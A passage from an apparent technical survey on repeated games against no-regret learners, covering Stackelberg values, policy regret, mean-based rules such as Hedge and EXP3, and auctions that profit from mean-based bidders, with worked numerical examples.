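The response b is at least as good as any other action against α and better by κ against α′, so it is better by at least δκ against the mixture. With δ = 0.1, the probability of Up falls from 50% to 45%, and Right becomes better than Left by 0.1.

The rest of the proof counts rounds. Let R(T) be the bound on the learner's expected regret. Each round in which the learner plays something other than b costs it at least δκ on average, so the expected number of such rounds is at most

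$$\frac{R(T)}{\delta\kappa}.$$

Since δ and κ stay the same as T grows, this number is o(T). In all other rounds the optimizer earns (1 − δ)V + δu_O(α′, b) on average. Its expected total is therefore at least

$$VT - \delta\,\bigl(V-u_O(\alpha',b)\bigr)\,T - o(T).$$

The optimizer can make the middle term an arbitrarily small share of T by choosing a small enough δ. In the example, the adjustment reduces the optimizer's payoff by 0.1 × (2.5 − 2) = 0.05 per round.

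A smaller δ brings the optimizer closer to V, but the learner takes longer to distinguish the two columns. Given Hedge's regret bound of 59 points over 10,000 rounds, the optimizer's best choice is to play Up about 42% of the time, which guarantees it about 2.35 per round. Over a million rounds, it can play Up nearly 48% of the time and guarantee itself 2.45.

The opponent can earn VT − o(T), with no fixed loss per round, by letting δ shrink slowly as T grows. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) states the result in this form.

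The argument uses only the regret bound, so it also covers bandit feedback, but a learner that sees less may take longer to settle. Over 10,000 rounds, EXP3's regret bound for this game is 310 points, so the optimizer is guaranteed only 2.15 per round.

### Where the condition on dominated actions comes in

The proof needs a strategy α′ that makes b strictly best. In Deng and colleagues' definition, an action is *weakly dominated* if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer can play. If b is not weakly dominated, then for each mixture of the other actions there is some optimizer action against which b does strictly better. That action may differ from one mixture to the next, but the minimax theorem turns them into a single mixed strategy α′ against which b is strictly better than all the others. (Deng and colleagues use Farkas's lemma,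 a closely related result about linear inequalities.)

The theorem can fail without this condition, as in the following game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The learner does equally well with Left and Right against Up, but does worse with Right against Down. If the optimizer commits to Up, the definition of the Stackelberg value assumes that the indifferent learner chooses Right, so V = 1. But a learner that always plays Left has no regret on any sequence of moves, and the optimizer earns 0 against it whatever it plays. No mixture of Up and Down makes Right strictly better than Left, so the optimizer cannot break the tie by changing its strategy.

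### Finding the strategy to commit to

The optimizer has to find α to use the theorem. Its mixed strategies form a continuum, and even a search restricted to probabilities that are multiples of, say, 1% takes time that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published an efficient method in 2006. It takes each learner action b in turn and asks how much the optimizer can earn if it has to make b a best response:

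$$\max_{\alpha}\; u_O(\alpha,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_L(\alpha,b)\ge u_L(\alpha,b')\ \text{ for every } b',$$

where $u_L$ is the learner's expected payoff. The objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities of α, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The largest of the answers is V.

In the game above, the answer for Left is 1, with Up played all the time, and the answer for Right is 2.5, with Up played half the time.

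Conitzer points out that nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games. Against a low-regret learner, the optimizer can instead solve an easier problem whose solution gives it at least as high a payoff.

### Why a fixed strategy earns no more than V

If the optimizer plays a fixed mixed strategy α, the learner loses some fixed amount per round from each action that is not a best response to α. A low-regret learner therefore plays such actions in only o(T) rounds and plays a best response in the rest. By definition, V is the most the optimizer can earn per round from a mixed strategy and a best response to it, so the optimizer's total is at most VT + o(T).

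The optimizer can gain only a little from the learner's slowness by playing Up slightly more than half the time. If it plays Up with probability 1/2 + d and the learner stays on Right for a while, the optimizer earns 2.5 + d per round in that period, and the learner earns 2d less per round than it would on Left. The optimizer's gain is therefore at most half of the learner's regret, or about 30 points in 10,000 rounds. Hartline derives a similar limit for every finite game, with a constant that depends on the payoffs in place of one half.

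To earn more than V by an amount proportional to T, the optimizer has to change its strategy during the game. Changing strategy does not help when the learner has only two actions, as here, but Deng and colleagues show that it can help when the learner has three.

A stricter standard such as low swap regret would not help the learner, because it is already best responding in nearly every round. When the optimizer plays Up 45% of the time, the best replacement for either action is Right, which the learner is already playing. A learner with low swap regret therefore also gets 0.55.

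### Opponents who react to the learner's moves

The learner earns much less than in equilibrium without making any identifiable mistake. Older work had criticized regret for missing losses of this size, but it attributed them to opponents who react to the learner's moves.

*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) considers a learner that chooses among several strategies, called experts. De Farias and Megiddo criticize low-regret rules for ignoring that the opponent might have played differently in response to each expert. Their main example is again the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

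They proposed a rule under which the learner follows one expert for several rounds at a stretch and judges it only by what it actually earned in those rounds. The stretches get longer each time the learner returns to an expert, which gives the opponent's reaction time to show. In the i-th stretch, the learner picks an expert at random with probability 1/i and otherwise follows the one with the best average so far.

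In the long run, this rule does as well as the best expert would have done alone, provided the opponent is *flexible*. An opponent is flexible if an expert's average payoff from any point onwards approaches a value that does not depend on what happened before. De Farias and Megiddo use a guessing game to show why some such condition is necessary. The opponent has a secret string of heads and tails. If the learner's first moves match it, the opponent plays tails from then on and the learner can win every round. Otherwise, the opponent tosses a fair coin for the rest of the game. The learner has only one chance to guess the string and cannot learn anything useful before that chance is gone.

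The same criticism led Arora and colleagues to policy regret. For the exact definition, let $r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the learner's payoff in round t after it has played the actions $x_1$ to $x_t$, so that the payoff may depend on all its earlier moves. If $X_1,\dots,X_T$ are the actions it actually plays, its policy regret is

$$\max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\dots,y)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right].$$

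Ordinary regret uses $r_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the first sum. This assumes that the learner plays y while the opponent keeps reacting to the original moves, which could never happen. Arora and colleagues add that a rule can then achieve low regret either by earning a lot or by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", that is, by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

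Their proof that no rule can always keep policy regret low uses the opponent who punishes the learner for the rest of the game if its first action is y. If the learner plays y first with probability p, its policy regret is about pT. The opponent knows the rule, so it can choose y to be the learner's most likely first action. With N actions, p is then at least 1/N, so the policy regret is linear in T.

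The opponent can also target a specific rule. Against EXP3, it can simulate the algorithm to recompute the learner's probabilities in every round, then assign each action a loss equal to its probability. EXP3 moves away from actions whose losses have grown, so it ends up playing all actions about equally often and suffers a linear loss. If the learner had stuck to one action, the simulated EXP3 would have moved away from that action, reducing its loss in later rounds and keeping the total sublinear.

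### Mini-batches against short memories

Policy regret can be low if the opponent's memory is limited. An opponent with memory m reacts only to the learner's last m moves, as tit for tat does with m = 1. Arora and colleagues group the rounds into batches of τ > m rounds. The learner takes one action per batch from an existing low-regret rule, plays it in every round of the batch, and feeds the average payoff back to the rule as if it came from a single round.

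Only the first m rounds of a batch can still be affected by what the learner played before it. From then on, the opponent has seen nothing but the current action in its memory and behaves exactly as if the learner had always played it. If the original rule has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

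The term Tm/τ accounts for the first m rounds of each batch, and the final τ accounts for an incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the disturbance from earlier moves but give the rule fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, a batch length of order $T^{1/3}$ best balances these effects and gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. This is worse than the usual square root of T, but policy regret per round still goes to zero.

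Against tit for tat in a game of a million rounds, the batches are about 47 rounds long. With the payoffs used earlier, a batch of cooperation yields about 2/3 of a point per round and a batch of defection yields only slightly more than 1/3, so the rule learns to cooperate. The bound on policy regret is about 42,700 points, so the learner earns at least 624,000. An ordinary low-regret learner would earn about 333,000.

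Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider a fixed memory of m rounds too restrictive for games. Even if both players' strategies have short memories, one early move by the learner can affect play far more than m rounds later, because each move can influence the other player's next move. The paper defines a version of policy regret that also compares the learner with strategies that react to the opponent and change over time. It proves that this regret can stay sublinear only under certain limits on memory and on how much the comparison strategies vary.

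### An opponent who never reacts

The optimizer who plays Up 45% of the time has no memory, so the learner's policy regret equals its ordinary regret, and both are close to zero. If the learner had always played Left, it would have earned 0.45 per round instead of 0.55.

Once the optimizer has chosen a strategy and never reacts, the learner finds the best response, and no other rule could have done noticeably better. But the optimizer chose 45% because it expected a low-regret learner, and it would have chosen differently if it had expected another rule.

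Suppose the optimizer knows before the game that the learner will always play Left. Up then gives the optimizer 1 and Down gives it 0, so it plays Up in every round, and the learner earns 1 each time. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner earns about 4,500 points more than a low-regret learner would. Always playing Left does not guarantee low regret, because against an optimizer who always played Down, it would earn nothing while Right would earn 1 in every round. But an optimizer with these payoffs has no reason to play Down against a learner who always plays Left.

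The learner thus loses because the optimizer knows what rule it uses. The optimizer only needs to know that the rule has low regret, since this implies that the learner will move to Right if Right's payoff is even slightly higher.

Policy regret can capture this loss if applied to the choice of rule. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* considers opponents who respond to the learner's recent policies, and compares the learner with the best policy, judged against the long-run response that policy would have met. Here the optimizer's response to "always Left" is Up, so the comparison payoff is 1 and the learner's policy regret is 0.45 per round.

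But an opponent with a short memory lets the learner try several policies and see how it responds to each, while an optimizer who settles on a strategy before round 1 responds only once. The learner's choice of rule then resembles the first move in Arora and colleagues' impossibility proof, because it determines the payoffs of all later rounds and the learner cannot take it back.

Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (*Is Knowledge Power?*, 2024) describe this choice as a move in a *meta-game*, in which each player picks an algorithm for the whole repeated game. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, 2024) study which algorithm a player should commit to if the opponent will see it and respond optimally. They find that any no-regret rule is a good choice in zero-sum games, but not necessarily in other games.

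The commitments Collina and colleagues construct rely on threats. In the game above, the learner could play Right as long as the optimizer plays Down, and switch permanently to Left after the first Up. The optimizer then does best by playing Down until the last round. It earns 2 per round and the learner earns 1, so the optimizer is better off than in equilibrium and the learner loses almost nothing. A low-regret learner cannot make this threat. If the optimizer played Up once and Down in every later round, a learner that carried out the threat would lose a point in each remaining round, and its regret would be linear.

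To choose such a rule, the learner has to know the optimizer's payoffs and be sure that the optimizer will find out about the rule in time. If the optimizer plays Up 45% of the time regardless, a learner that always plays Left earns less than Hedge does. If the optimizer's payoffs made it prefer Down against Left, the same learner would earn nothing. Low-regret rules avoid these risks because they need no information about the opponent.

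Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find that a player without full knowledge of the game may be unable to earn its Stackelberg value, even if it chooses its algorithm strategically. They show that when one player knows the game fully, the meta-game always has an equilibrium in which that player earns its Stackelberg value. But they also construct a case in which no equilibrium gives the less informed player its Stackelberg value.

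## 2017: the mean-based class is defined, and how it relates to low regret

An optimizer that plays a fixed mixed strategy can wait for the learner to settle, so it only needs to know the learner's regret bound. To change its strategy during the game, it also needs to know when the learner will switch actions. Braverman and colleagues met this problem in 2017, when they asked how much a seller can earn from a buyer who bids using EXP3. The selling plan they found relies only on the fact that EXP3 rarely plays an action whose score is far behind another's. They defined the mean-based class by this property and proved that Hedge and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader also have it, so the same plan works against all three. Because the scores are enough to predict such a learner's next move, Deng and colleagues treat them as a state that the optimizer steers with its own moves.

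### Why the standard rules are mean-based

For Hedge the proof takes one line. Suppose that action i is more than γT points behind action j. Hedge's probabilities are proportional to the weights $e^{\eta S_t(i)}$, and the sum of all weights is at least as large as the weight of j alone, so

$$p_{i,t} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\eta S_t(i)}}{e^{\eta S_t(j)}} \;=\; e^{-\eta\,(S_t(j)-S_t(i))} \;<\; e^{-\eta\gamma T}.$$

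Hedge is therefore gamma-mean-based whenever $e^{-\eta\gamma T}\le\gamma$. With three actions, 10,000 rounds and the usual learning rate of 0.0296, ηT is 296. A gamma of 0.0144 just meets the condition, since $e^{-4.27}$ is 0.0140. Hedge then plays any action more than 144 points behind another with probability at most 1.4%. In a game of a million rounds, gamma falls to about 0.0021 and the required lag grows to about 2,100 points.

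Braverman and colleagues use a lower learning rate, $\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$, which is 0.0105 here. Gamma is then about 0.033, so an action may have to trail the best one by about 330 points before the learner drops it.

Hedge satisfies the mean-based definition with γ = ln(ηT)/(ηT) whenever ηT is at least 3, so it is mean-based if ηT grows without limit. Its regret bound, (ln N)/η + ηT/8, is sublinear only if ηT grows without limit and η goes to zero. Hedge is therefore mean-based at every fixed learning rate for which this bound guarantees low regret.

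Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the argument to other members of FTRL. If an action far behind had much probability, the learner could shift a little of it to the leader and gain more score than it lost to the penalty, so its choice would not have been optimal. How far behind the action has to be depends on the penalty. At the same learning rate of 0.0296, a penalty of half the sum of squared probabilities gives zero probability to any action more than 34 points behind. The *log barrier*, $-\sum_i \ln y_i$, becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so poor actions keep more probability. With this penalty, an action 144 points behind can still have a probability of 18%, and gamma is about 0.056.

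In Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, an action that is g points behind another can be chosen only if its random bonus is at least g. With the coin-flip bonuses described earlier, the probability of such a bonus is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^g$, which falls exponentially in g, as in Hedge. For ε = 0.0145 and 10,000 rounds, gamma is about 0.025. Braverman and colleagues draw new, exponentially distributed bonuses in every round, but the reasoning is the same.

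EXP3 takes more work because it runs on estimated scores. The error in an action's estimated score changes in every round by an amount that averages zero. Braverman and colleagues give each action a probability of at least ε, so no single estimate exceeds 1/ε. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of such changes can drift, then implies that an estimated score is within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2T\ln T}}{\varepsilon}$$

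of the true one with probability at least 1 − 2/T. If an action's true lag is well over twice this margin, its estimated lag is large too, and the argument for Hedge applies. What remains is the probability ε from exploration and the small chance of an unusually bad estimate.

The proof requires EXP3 to explore a lot. Braverman and colleagues choose $\varepsilon = T^{-1/4}$, which gives each action a probability of at least 10% in a game of 10,000 rounds. Even so, the margin is about 4,300 points, far too wide to be useful in a game of that length. Under their formula, gamma is below 1 only when the game lasts nearly 600 million rounds or more. If EXP3 explores less, with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the best regret rate requires, the margin grows at least as fast as $T$ and the proof fails. Durmann and Kleber therefore mark the versions they test with this little exploration as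 "maybe" mean-based.

### Mean-based rules with high regret

Follow-the-Leader never plays an action whose total reward so far is lower than another's, so it satisfies the definition with gamma equal to zero. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the mean-based rules. Its regret on the alternating sequence is still T/2.

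Hedge with too high a learning rate has the same problem in a milder form. With η = 1 and 10,000 rounds, it is mean-based with a gamma of 0.0009, and it almost never plays an action that is 10 points behind. But on the alternating sequence, it puts 62% probability on the leading action, which always pays 0 in the next round, and its regret is about 1,200 points.

These rules fail because they follow the scores too closely. Durmann and Kleber show that a larger gamma doesn't guarantee low regret either. In their version of the definition, gamma may vary by round, and the limit applies to any action more than $\gamma_t t$ points behind after t rounds. On the alternating sequence, the two scores are half a point apart after every round. If $\gamma_t$ is below 1/(2t), the limit always applies to the trailing action, so every rule with this rate has to play the leader and has linear regret.

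If $\gamma_t$ is 1/(2t) or more, the limit never applies on this sequence, so the definition allows the learner to play A, B, A, B and so on, choosing the action that pays 0 each time. The rule is mean-based on all other sequences as long as it avoids any action that is behind by more than $\gamma_t t$. This mean-based rule has a regret of 5,000 points over 10,000 rounds. Durmann and Kleber scale the payoffs so that the construction works for any rate of at least c/t, with c up to one half and a regret of about c per round. Typical rates for standard rules are much larger, around $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the definition also allows such high-regret rules at those rates.

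A low regret bound therefore has to come from how a rule behaves when the scores are close, where the mean-based property does not constrain it. Hedge randomizes almost evenly when scores are close. Durmann and Kleber prove that a version of EXP3 is mean-based and has low regret, even with bandit feedback and an unknown number of rounds. It uses a learning rate of $t^{-1/3}$ and explores with probability $t^{-1/4}$, or in about 1,300 of the first 10,000 rounds. Their regret bound grows like $T^{11/12}$, so in long games, halving the bound per round requires 4,096 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for the usual square-root bounds.

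### Low-regret rules that are not mean-based

The following sequence separates mean-based rules from several other low-regret rules.

| Rounds | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Final score | 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A mean-based learner soon settles on A and stays there until C's total catches up, around round 6,000. It then plays C almost until the end, because B's total doesn't reach C's until the last round. The learner earns about 5,000 points, so its regret is close to zero. But in the roughly 4,000 rounds in which it plays C, B would have earned twice as many points, so its swap regret is about 2,000 points. If the two phases grow in proportion to T, every mean-based rule has swap regret of about 0.2T. So with three or more actions, no mean-based rule guarantees low swap regret.

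Hartline attributes the difference to the records the learner keeps. A typical rule with low swap regret has a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which the learner played that action. When the learner moves from A to C, the record for C has few entries from the first half of the game. B beats C in nearly all the new entries, so the learner soon moves to B, even though B's total score is still about 2,000 points behind.

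A learner can also discard old rounds, most simply by restarting Hedge every 1,000 rounds with all scores at zero. No single action can earn more over the whole game than the combined earnings of the best action in each of the ten blocks, so the total regret is at most the sum of the blocks' regrets. Hedge guarantees at most 23.4 points of regret per block, or 234 in total, compared with 74 without restarts. In the example, the learner plays B soon after round 5,000, when B is almost 3,000 points behind A, and earns at least 7,766 points. In general, regret stays sublinear as long as the blocks get longer as T grows, however slowly.

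Forgetting old rounds raises the learner's regret bound. Braverman and colleagues defend the mean-based learner by asking how it should know whether recent bad rounds are "the new norm and not an anomaly". Restarting alone also doesn't protect the learner from an optimizer who knows when the restarts happen, because each block between restarts is a shorter game against a mean-based learner.

*Online gradient descent* forgets without restarting. The learner adds η times each action's latest payoff to its current probability, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Once A has a probability of 1, further good rounds for A change nothing, so A gains no extra lead for B to overcome later. With η = 0.01, the learner moves entirely from A to B in the first 200 rounds of the second half, and its regret on any sequence of 10,000 rounds is at most about 183 points.

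*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) lists online gradient descent as a mean-based rule. This is correct for a different version, which adds up all past payoffs and then takes the valid probabilities nearest to η times those totals. That version is FTRL with half the sum of squared probabilities as its penalty. The two versions have similar names and regret bounds, but an optimizer would have to plan differently against each.

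### Other versions of the definition

In the original definition, the permitted lag γT is the same in every round and depends on the length of the game. Deng, Hu and colleagues wanted to study bidders who do not know how long they will take part, so they compare average payoffs. If an action's average after $t$ rounds is more than $\gamma_t$ below another's, the bidder plays it in the next round with probability at most $\gamma_t$, which decreases to zero. (They multiply the threshold by the largest possible payoff, which is 1 here.) A gap of $\gamma_t$ in average payoff equals the lag of $\gamma_t t$ in scores used above.

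A rule that meets this version also meets the original one. Suppose $\gamma_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The rule then meets the original definition with a gamma of 0.05, which allows a lag of 500 points. In the first 400 rounds, no action can be that far behind. From then on, $\gamma_t$ is at most 0.05, and a lag of 500 points exceeds $\gamma_t t$, which is never more than 100. The same reasoning works for any $\gamma_t$ that goes to zero, with a suitable gamma for each T.

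If $T$ is unknown, Hedge needs a learning rate that decreases over time, and whether the rule is mean-based depends on how the learner applies that rate. If the learner multiplies the whole score by the current rate, using weights $e^{\eta_t S_t(i)}$, all past rounds count equally and the rule is mean-based. Durmann and Kleber add a little exploration to this version. With $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, they obtain $\gamma_t = \ln(\sqrt{t}+5)/\sqrt{t}$, which is 0.047 at round 10,000.

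If the learner instead multiplies each payoff by the rate of its own round, early payoffs permanently count more. Deng, Hu and colleagues point out that this version is not mean-based. With a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the first 2,500 rounds carry as much weight as the next 7,500. If A pays 1 in each of the first 2,500 rounds and B pays 1 in each of the next 7,500, the learner stays with A until nearly the end, when B is 5,000 points ahead. Its regret is about 5,000 points, or T/2 if the two periods grow with T, so this version is not no-regret either.

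For the two versions that differ in whether the scores include the current round, Durmann and Kleber give exact conversions. A rule that satisfies the version including the current round with rate $\gamma_t$ satisfies the other version with

$$\gamma_t' = \frac{\gamma_t + \frac{1}{t+1}}{1-\frac{1}{t+1}},$$

and in the opposite direction the new rate is $(\gamma_t + 1/t)/(1+1/t)$. Either way, a gamma of 0.02 becomes about 0.03 at round 100 and 0.0201 at round 10,000.

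With many actions, the definition may not guarantee the best action much probability. If gamma is 0.02 and 99 actions are far behind, each can still have a probability of just over 1%, which leaves almost nothing for the best action. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore also use a *setwise* version, which limits the total probability of all the actions that are far behind. This limit is set separately from the lag that counts as far behind. Any gamma-mean-based rule satisfies the setwise version with a limit of N times gamma.

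### How small gamma can be under bandit feedback

With full feedback, $\gamma_t$ can be arbitrarily small. Under bandit feedback, the learner has to keep trying actions that look poor, and Durmann and Kleber prove that $\gamma_t$ cannot shrink faster than order $1/\sqrt{t}$ in this setting.

They compare two environments. In both, every action has reward 0 at first, and then action 1's reward rises to 1/2. Once action 1's total reward is just over $\gamma_t t$ ahead, a mean-based learner can play each of the other actions with probability at most $\gamma_t$. At that point, action 2's reward rises to 1 in the second environment, while nothing changes in the first. Action 2 then gains 1/2 per round on action 1, so after about $4\gamma_t t$ rounds it leads by more than $\gamma_t t$, and the learner must play action 1 with probability at most $\gamma_t$.

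A learner that has not tried action 2 in the meantime has seen exactly the same payoffs in both environments. It must therefore behave as in the first one, where it has to keep playing action 1. The probability that it tries action 2 at least once in those rounds is at most about

$$4\gamma_t t\cdot\gamma_t = 4\gamma_t^2\,t.$$

If this is clearly less than 1, the learner plays action 1 too often in the second environment and violates the definition. So for large t, $\gamma_t$ must be at least about $1/(2\sqrt{t})$.

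At round 10,000, this bound is 0.005. A learner with a gamma of 0.002 would have only about 80 rounds to detect the change and could play action 2 with a probability of at most 0.2% in each, so it would miss the change at least 84% of the time. The argument also works when the learner is given T, with T in place of t, provided gamma is small enough for the reversal to fit into the game.

The best rates proved so far are much larger. Durmann and Kleber analyze a version of EXP3 and a generalization of *ε-greedy*, which plays the action with the best estimate except when it explores at random. Both have a gamma of order $(\ln t/t)^{1/4}$. Exploring with probability $\varepsilon_t$ adds about $\varepsilon_t$ to gamma, because some exploration goes to poor actions. Exploring less makes the estimated scores less accurate, and this error adds a term of order $\sqrt{\ln t}/(\varepsilon_t\sqrt{t})$.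 The two terms balance when $\varepsilon_t$ is of order $(\ln t/t)^{1/4}$.

For three actions and a million rounds, the proven gamma for EXP3 is about 0.64, while the lower bound is 0.0005. Nobody has shown which is closer to what a learner can achieve. In simulations with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the mean-based EXP3 found the best action only slightly more slowly than a version that explored less. The proven rate may therefore be a poor guide to how soon an optimizer can predict such a learner.

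## 2017 to 2024: auctions that take a learning bidder's gains

A mean-based learner keeps playing an action that has become a bad choice until another action's score catches up. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2017 that a seller can profit from this delay by giving a buyer the item for free at first and overcharging later. The buyer keeps bidding high because the free rounds still count toward that action's score.

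### The selling game

In their model the seller is the optimizer and a single buyer is the learner. The seller has one item to sell in each of T rounds. Each round, the buyer's value for the item is drawn afresh from a distribution that both sides know, but only the buyer sees the draw. The buyer chooses one of several bids. The seller has already set a probability of winning and a price for each bid, which may change from round to round, and the buyer learns them only after bidding. This resembles search advertising, where the search engine rarely publishes how it sets its minimum prices, so even an advertiser with no competitors for a keyword has to find out by trial what to bid.

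The seller must set rules under which a higher bid wins at least as often as a lower one and costs at least as much. The price may never exceed the bid, and a bid of 0 must win nothing and cost nothing.

A bid that suits a high value may be far too high for a low one, so the buyer runs a separate copy of its learning rule for each value. Each copy learns only from the rounds in which its own value comes up, and if the original rule is mean-based, so are the copies. Regret now compares the buyer with the best fixed bid for each value. (The mathematics is the same for a population of buyers, each with a fixed value and a learning rule of its own, one of whom arrives at random in each round.)

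Two benchmarks matter. The *welfare* is the buyer's average value, and it limits what the seller can earn per round. A low-regret buyer does almost as well as if it had always bid 0, so it cannot end up paying much more in total than the items were worth to it. The *monopoly revenue* is what the best fixed price earns,

$$\max_{p}\; p\cdot\Pr[v\ge p].$$

Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no one-round selling procedure earns more than monopoly revenue from a buyer who best responds. Monopoly revenue is therefore the Stackelberg value of the selling game, and a seller can get it from any low-regret buyer by posting the monopoly price in every round.

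### Free at first, overpriced later

In the main example of Braverman and colleagues, the buyer's value is 1/4 in half of the rounds on average, and in the other half it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. Expected welfare is therefore 1/2 per round. The buyer buys in every round at a price of 1/4, in half of the rounds on average at a price of 1/2, and in a quarter of them at a price of 1, so all three prices earn an expected 1/4 per round. Over 12,000 rounds, expected monopoly revenue is 3,000.

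Now the seller offers only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 1 always wins. It costs nothing in the first 6,000 rounds and 1 in the remaining 6,000. The table follows the score of the high bid for each value, as if that value came up in every round. (The copies' actual scores are smaller in proportion to how often their values occur, but they reach zero at the same time.)

| | Value ¼ | Value ½ | Value 1 |
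|---|---|---|---|
| Score after round 6,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Change per round after that | −¾ | −½ | 0 |
| Score after round 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Score after round 12,000 | −3,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Buyer stops bidding 1 after round | 8,000 | never | never |

The score of bidding 0 is always zero, so a mean-based buyer bids 1 as long as that bid's score in the table is clearly positive. In rounds 6,001 to 8,000 it buys at a price of 1 whatever its value, which brings the seller 2,000. In the last 4,000 rounds it buys only when its value is 1/2 or 1, which happens half the time and brings in another 2,000. The seller earns 4,000 in total, or T/3, compared with T/4 from the best fixed price.

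The buyer ends up with no regret at any of the three values. With value 1/4, it gains 1,500 in the free rounds and loses 1,500 by round 8,000, so it finishes at zero, the same as if it had always bid 0. With value 1/2, it also finishes at zero, as would either fixed bid. With value 1, it gets 6,000, which is what bidding 1 throughout would have earned.

A full strategy for this buyer assigns one of two bids to each of three values, so the buyer has eight possible strategies. The two-action result from the games in the earlier sections, where an optimizer gained nothing by changing its strategy, therefore doesn't apply. The price schedule lets the seller charge the buyer different amounts for different values. If the value were always 1/2 and the seller knew this, a fixed price of 1/2 would already take everything, and no schedule could improve on it.

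### Taking the whole value

With more bids to choose from, the seller can do much better than T/3. For every ε > 0, Braverman and colleagues construct an auction that earns at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Val}\cdot T - o(T)$$

from any mean-based buyer, where Val is the welfare. The seller does not need to know the distribution of values, because the same auction works for all of them.

The auction staggers many options like the high bid above. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds. Option 1 gives the item away in the first 1,000 rounds and charges 1 in all later ones. Option 2 wins nothing in the first 1,000 rounds, is free for the next 900, and then also costs 1. Option 3 wins nothing in the first 1,900 rounds and is free for the next 810. Each free period begins when the previous one ends and lasts a tenth of the remaining rounds. Options that start earlier count as higher bids because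 they always win at least as often and cost at least as much as later ones.

A buyer with value 1/2 then behaves as follows.

| Rounds | Option with the highest score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,500 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,501 to 1,900 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,901 to 2,350 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,351 to 2,710 | 3 | 0 |

After round 1,000, option 1 has a score of 500 and option 2 has a score of 0. In each round after that, option 1 loses half a point and option 2 gains half a point, so option 2 catches up after 500 rounds. Until then, the buyer pays 1 per round for something it could have had for free.

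With a value of v, the lead after the first free period is 1,000v. The old option then loses 1 − v per round and the new one gains v, so the gap closes by exactly one point per round and the buyer pays for 1,000v rounds. The same happens after every free period. Since the free periods together cover nearly the whole game, the buyer pays 1 in nearly a share v of all rounds, and its average payment is close to v. The seller never has to find out the value, because the buyer's own scores determine how long it goes on paying. (A buyer with a value above 0.9 never leaves option 1, and pays 9,000 in total.)

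With 22 such options and the three values of the example, the seller would earn about 4,520 out of a possible 5,000, compared with a monopoly revenue of 2,500. Shorter free periods and more options bring the seller's revenue closer to 5,000. This calculation assumes that the buyer switches as soon as the lead changes, which is approximately true only in long games. In 10,000 rounds, the last free period lasts about 109 rounds, too short for Hedge to distinguish the options reliably. As T increases, the free periods grow in proportion to it, while the lead required by Hedge grows more slowly.

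### Buyers who never bid above their value

This auction works only because the buyer bids far more than the item is worth to it, which is why Braverman and colleagues call the auction unnatural. Bidding above one's value can never help in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, or in most other common formats. A sensible buyer might therefore exclude such bids from the start and run its learning rule on the rest.

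The seller can still earn more than monopoly revenue from this buyer, but no longer the whole value. Let $v_1 < \dots < v_m$ be the possible values and $q_i$ their probabilities. Write $x_i$ for the share of rounds in which a buyer with value $v_i$ gets the item, and $u_i$ for its average gain per round. The most the seller can earn per round is the solution of a linear program:

$$\max\ \sum_i q_i\,(v_i x_i - u_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)\,x_j\ \text{ for all } j<i,$$

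with $u_i \ge 0$ and $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The objective is the value the buyer receives minus what it keeps, which is what it pays.

The constraint follows from low regret. A buyer with value $v_i$ could have bid $v_j$ in every round. It would never have paid more than $v_j$, so it would have gained at least $v_i - v_j$ each time it won. It would also have won at least as often as a buyer with value $v_j$ does, because that buyer never bids more than $v_j$ and higher bids win at least as often. This last step fails if the buyer with value $v_j$ overbids, since it may then win more often than a bid of $v_j$ would.

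In an auction where buyers have no reason to misreport their values, the corresponding constraint is stricter:

$$u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)\,x_j + u_j .$$

If a buyer with value $v_i$ pretends to have value $v_j$, it gets the item as often as a buyer with value $v_j$ and at the same prices. It therefore earns that buyer's gain $u_j$, plus $v_i - v_j$ each time it wins. The linear program leaves out the term $u_j$ because regret compares the learner only with fixed bids. A buyer with value $v_j$ may earn its gain by changing its bid at the right moment, and the regret of a learner with a higher value does not include what it would have gained by copying those changes.

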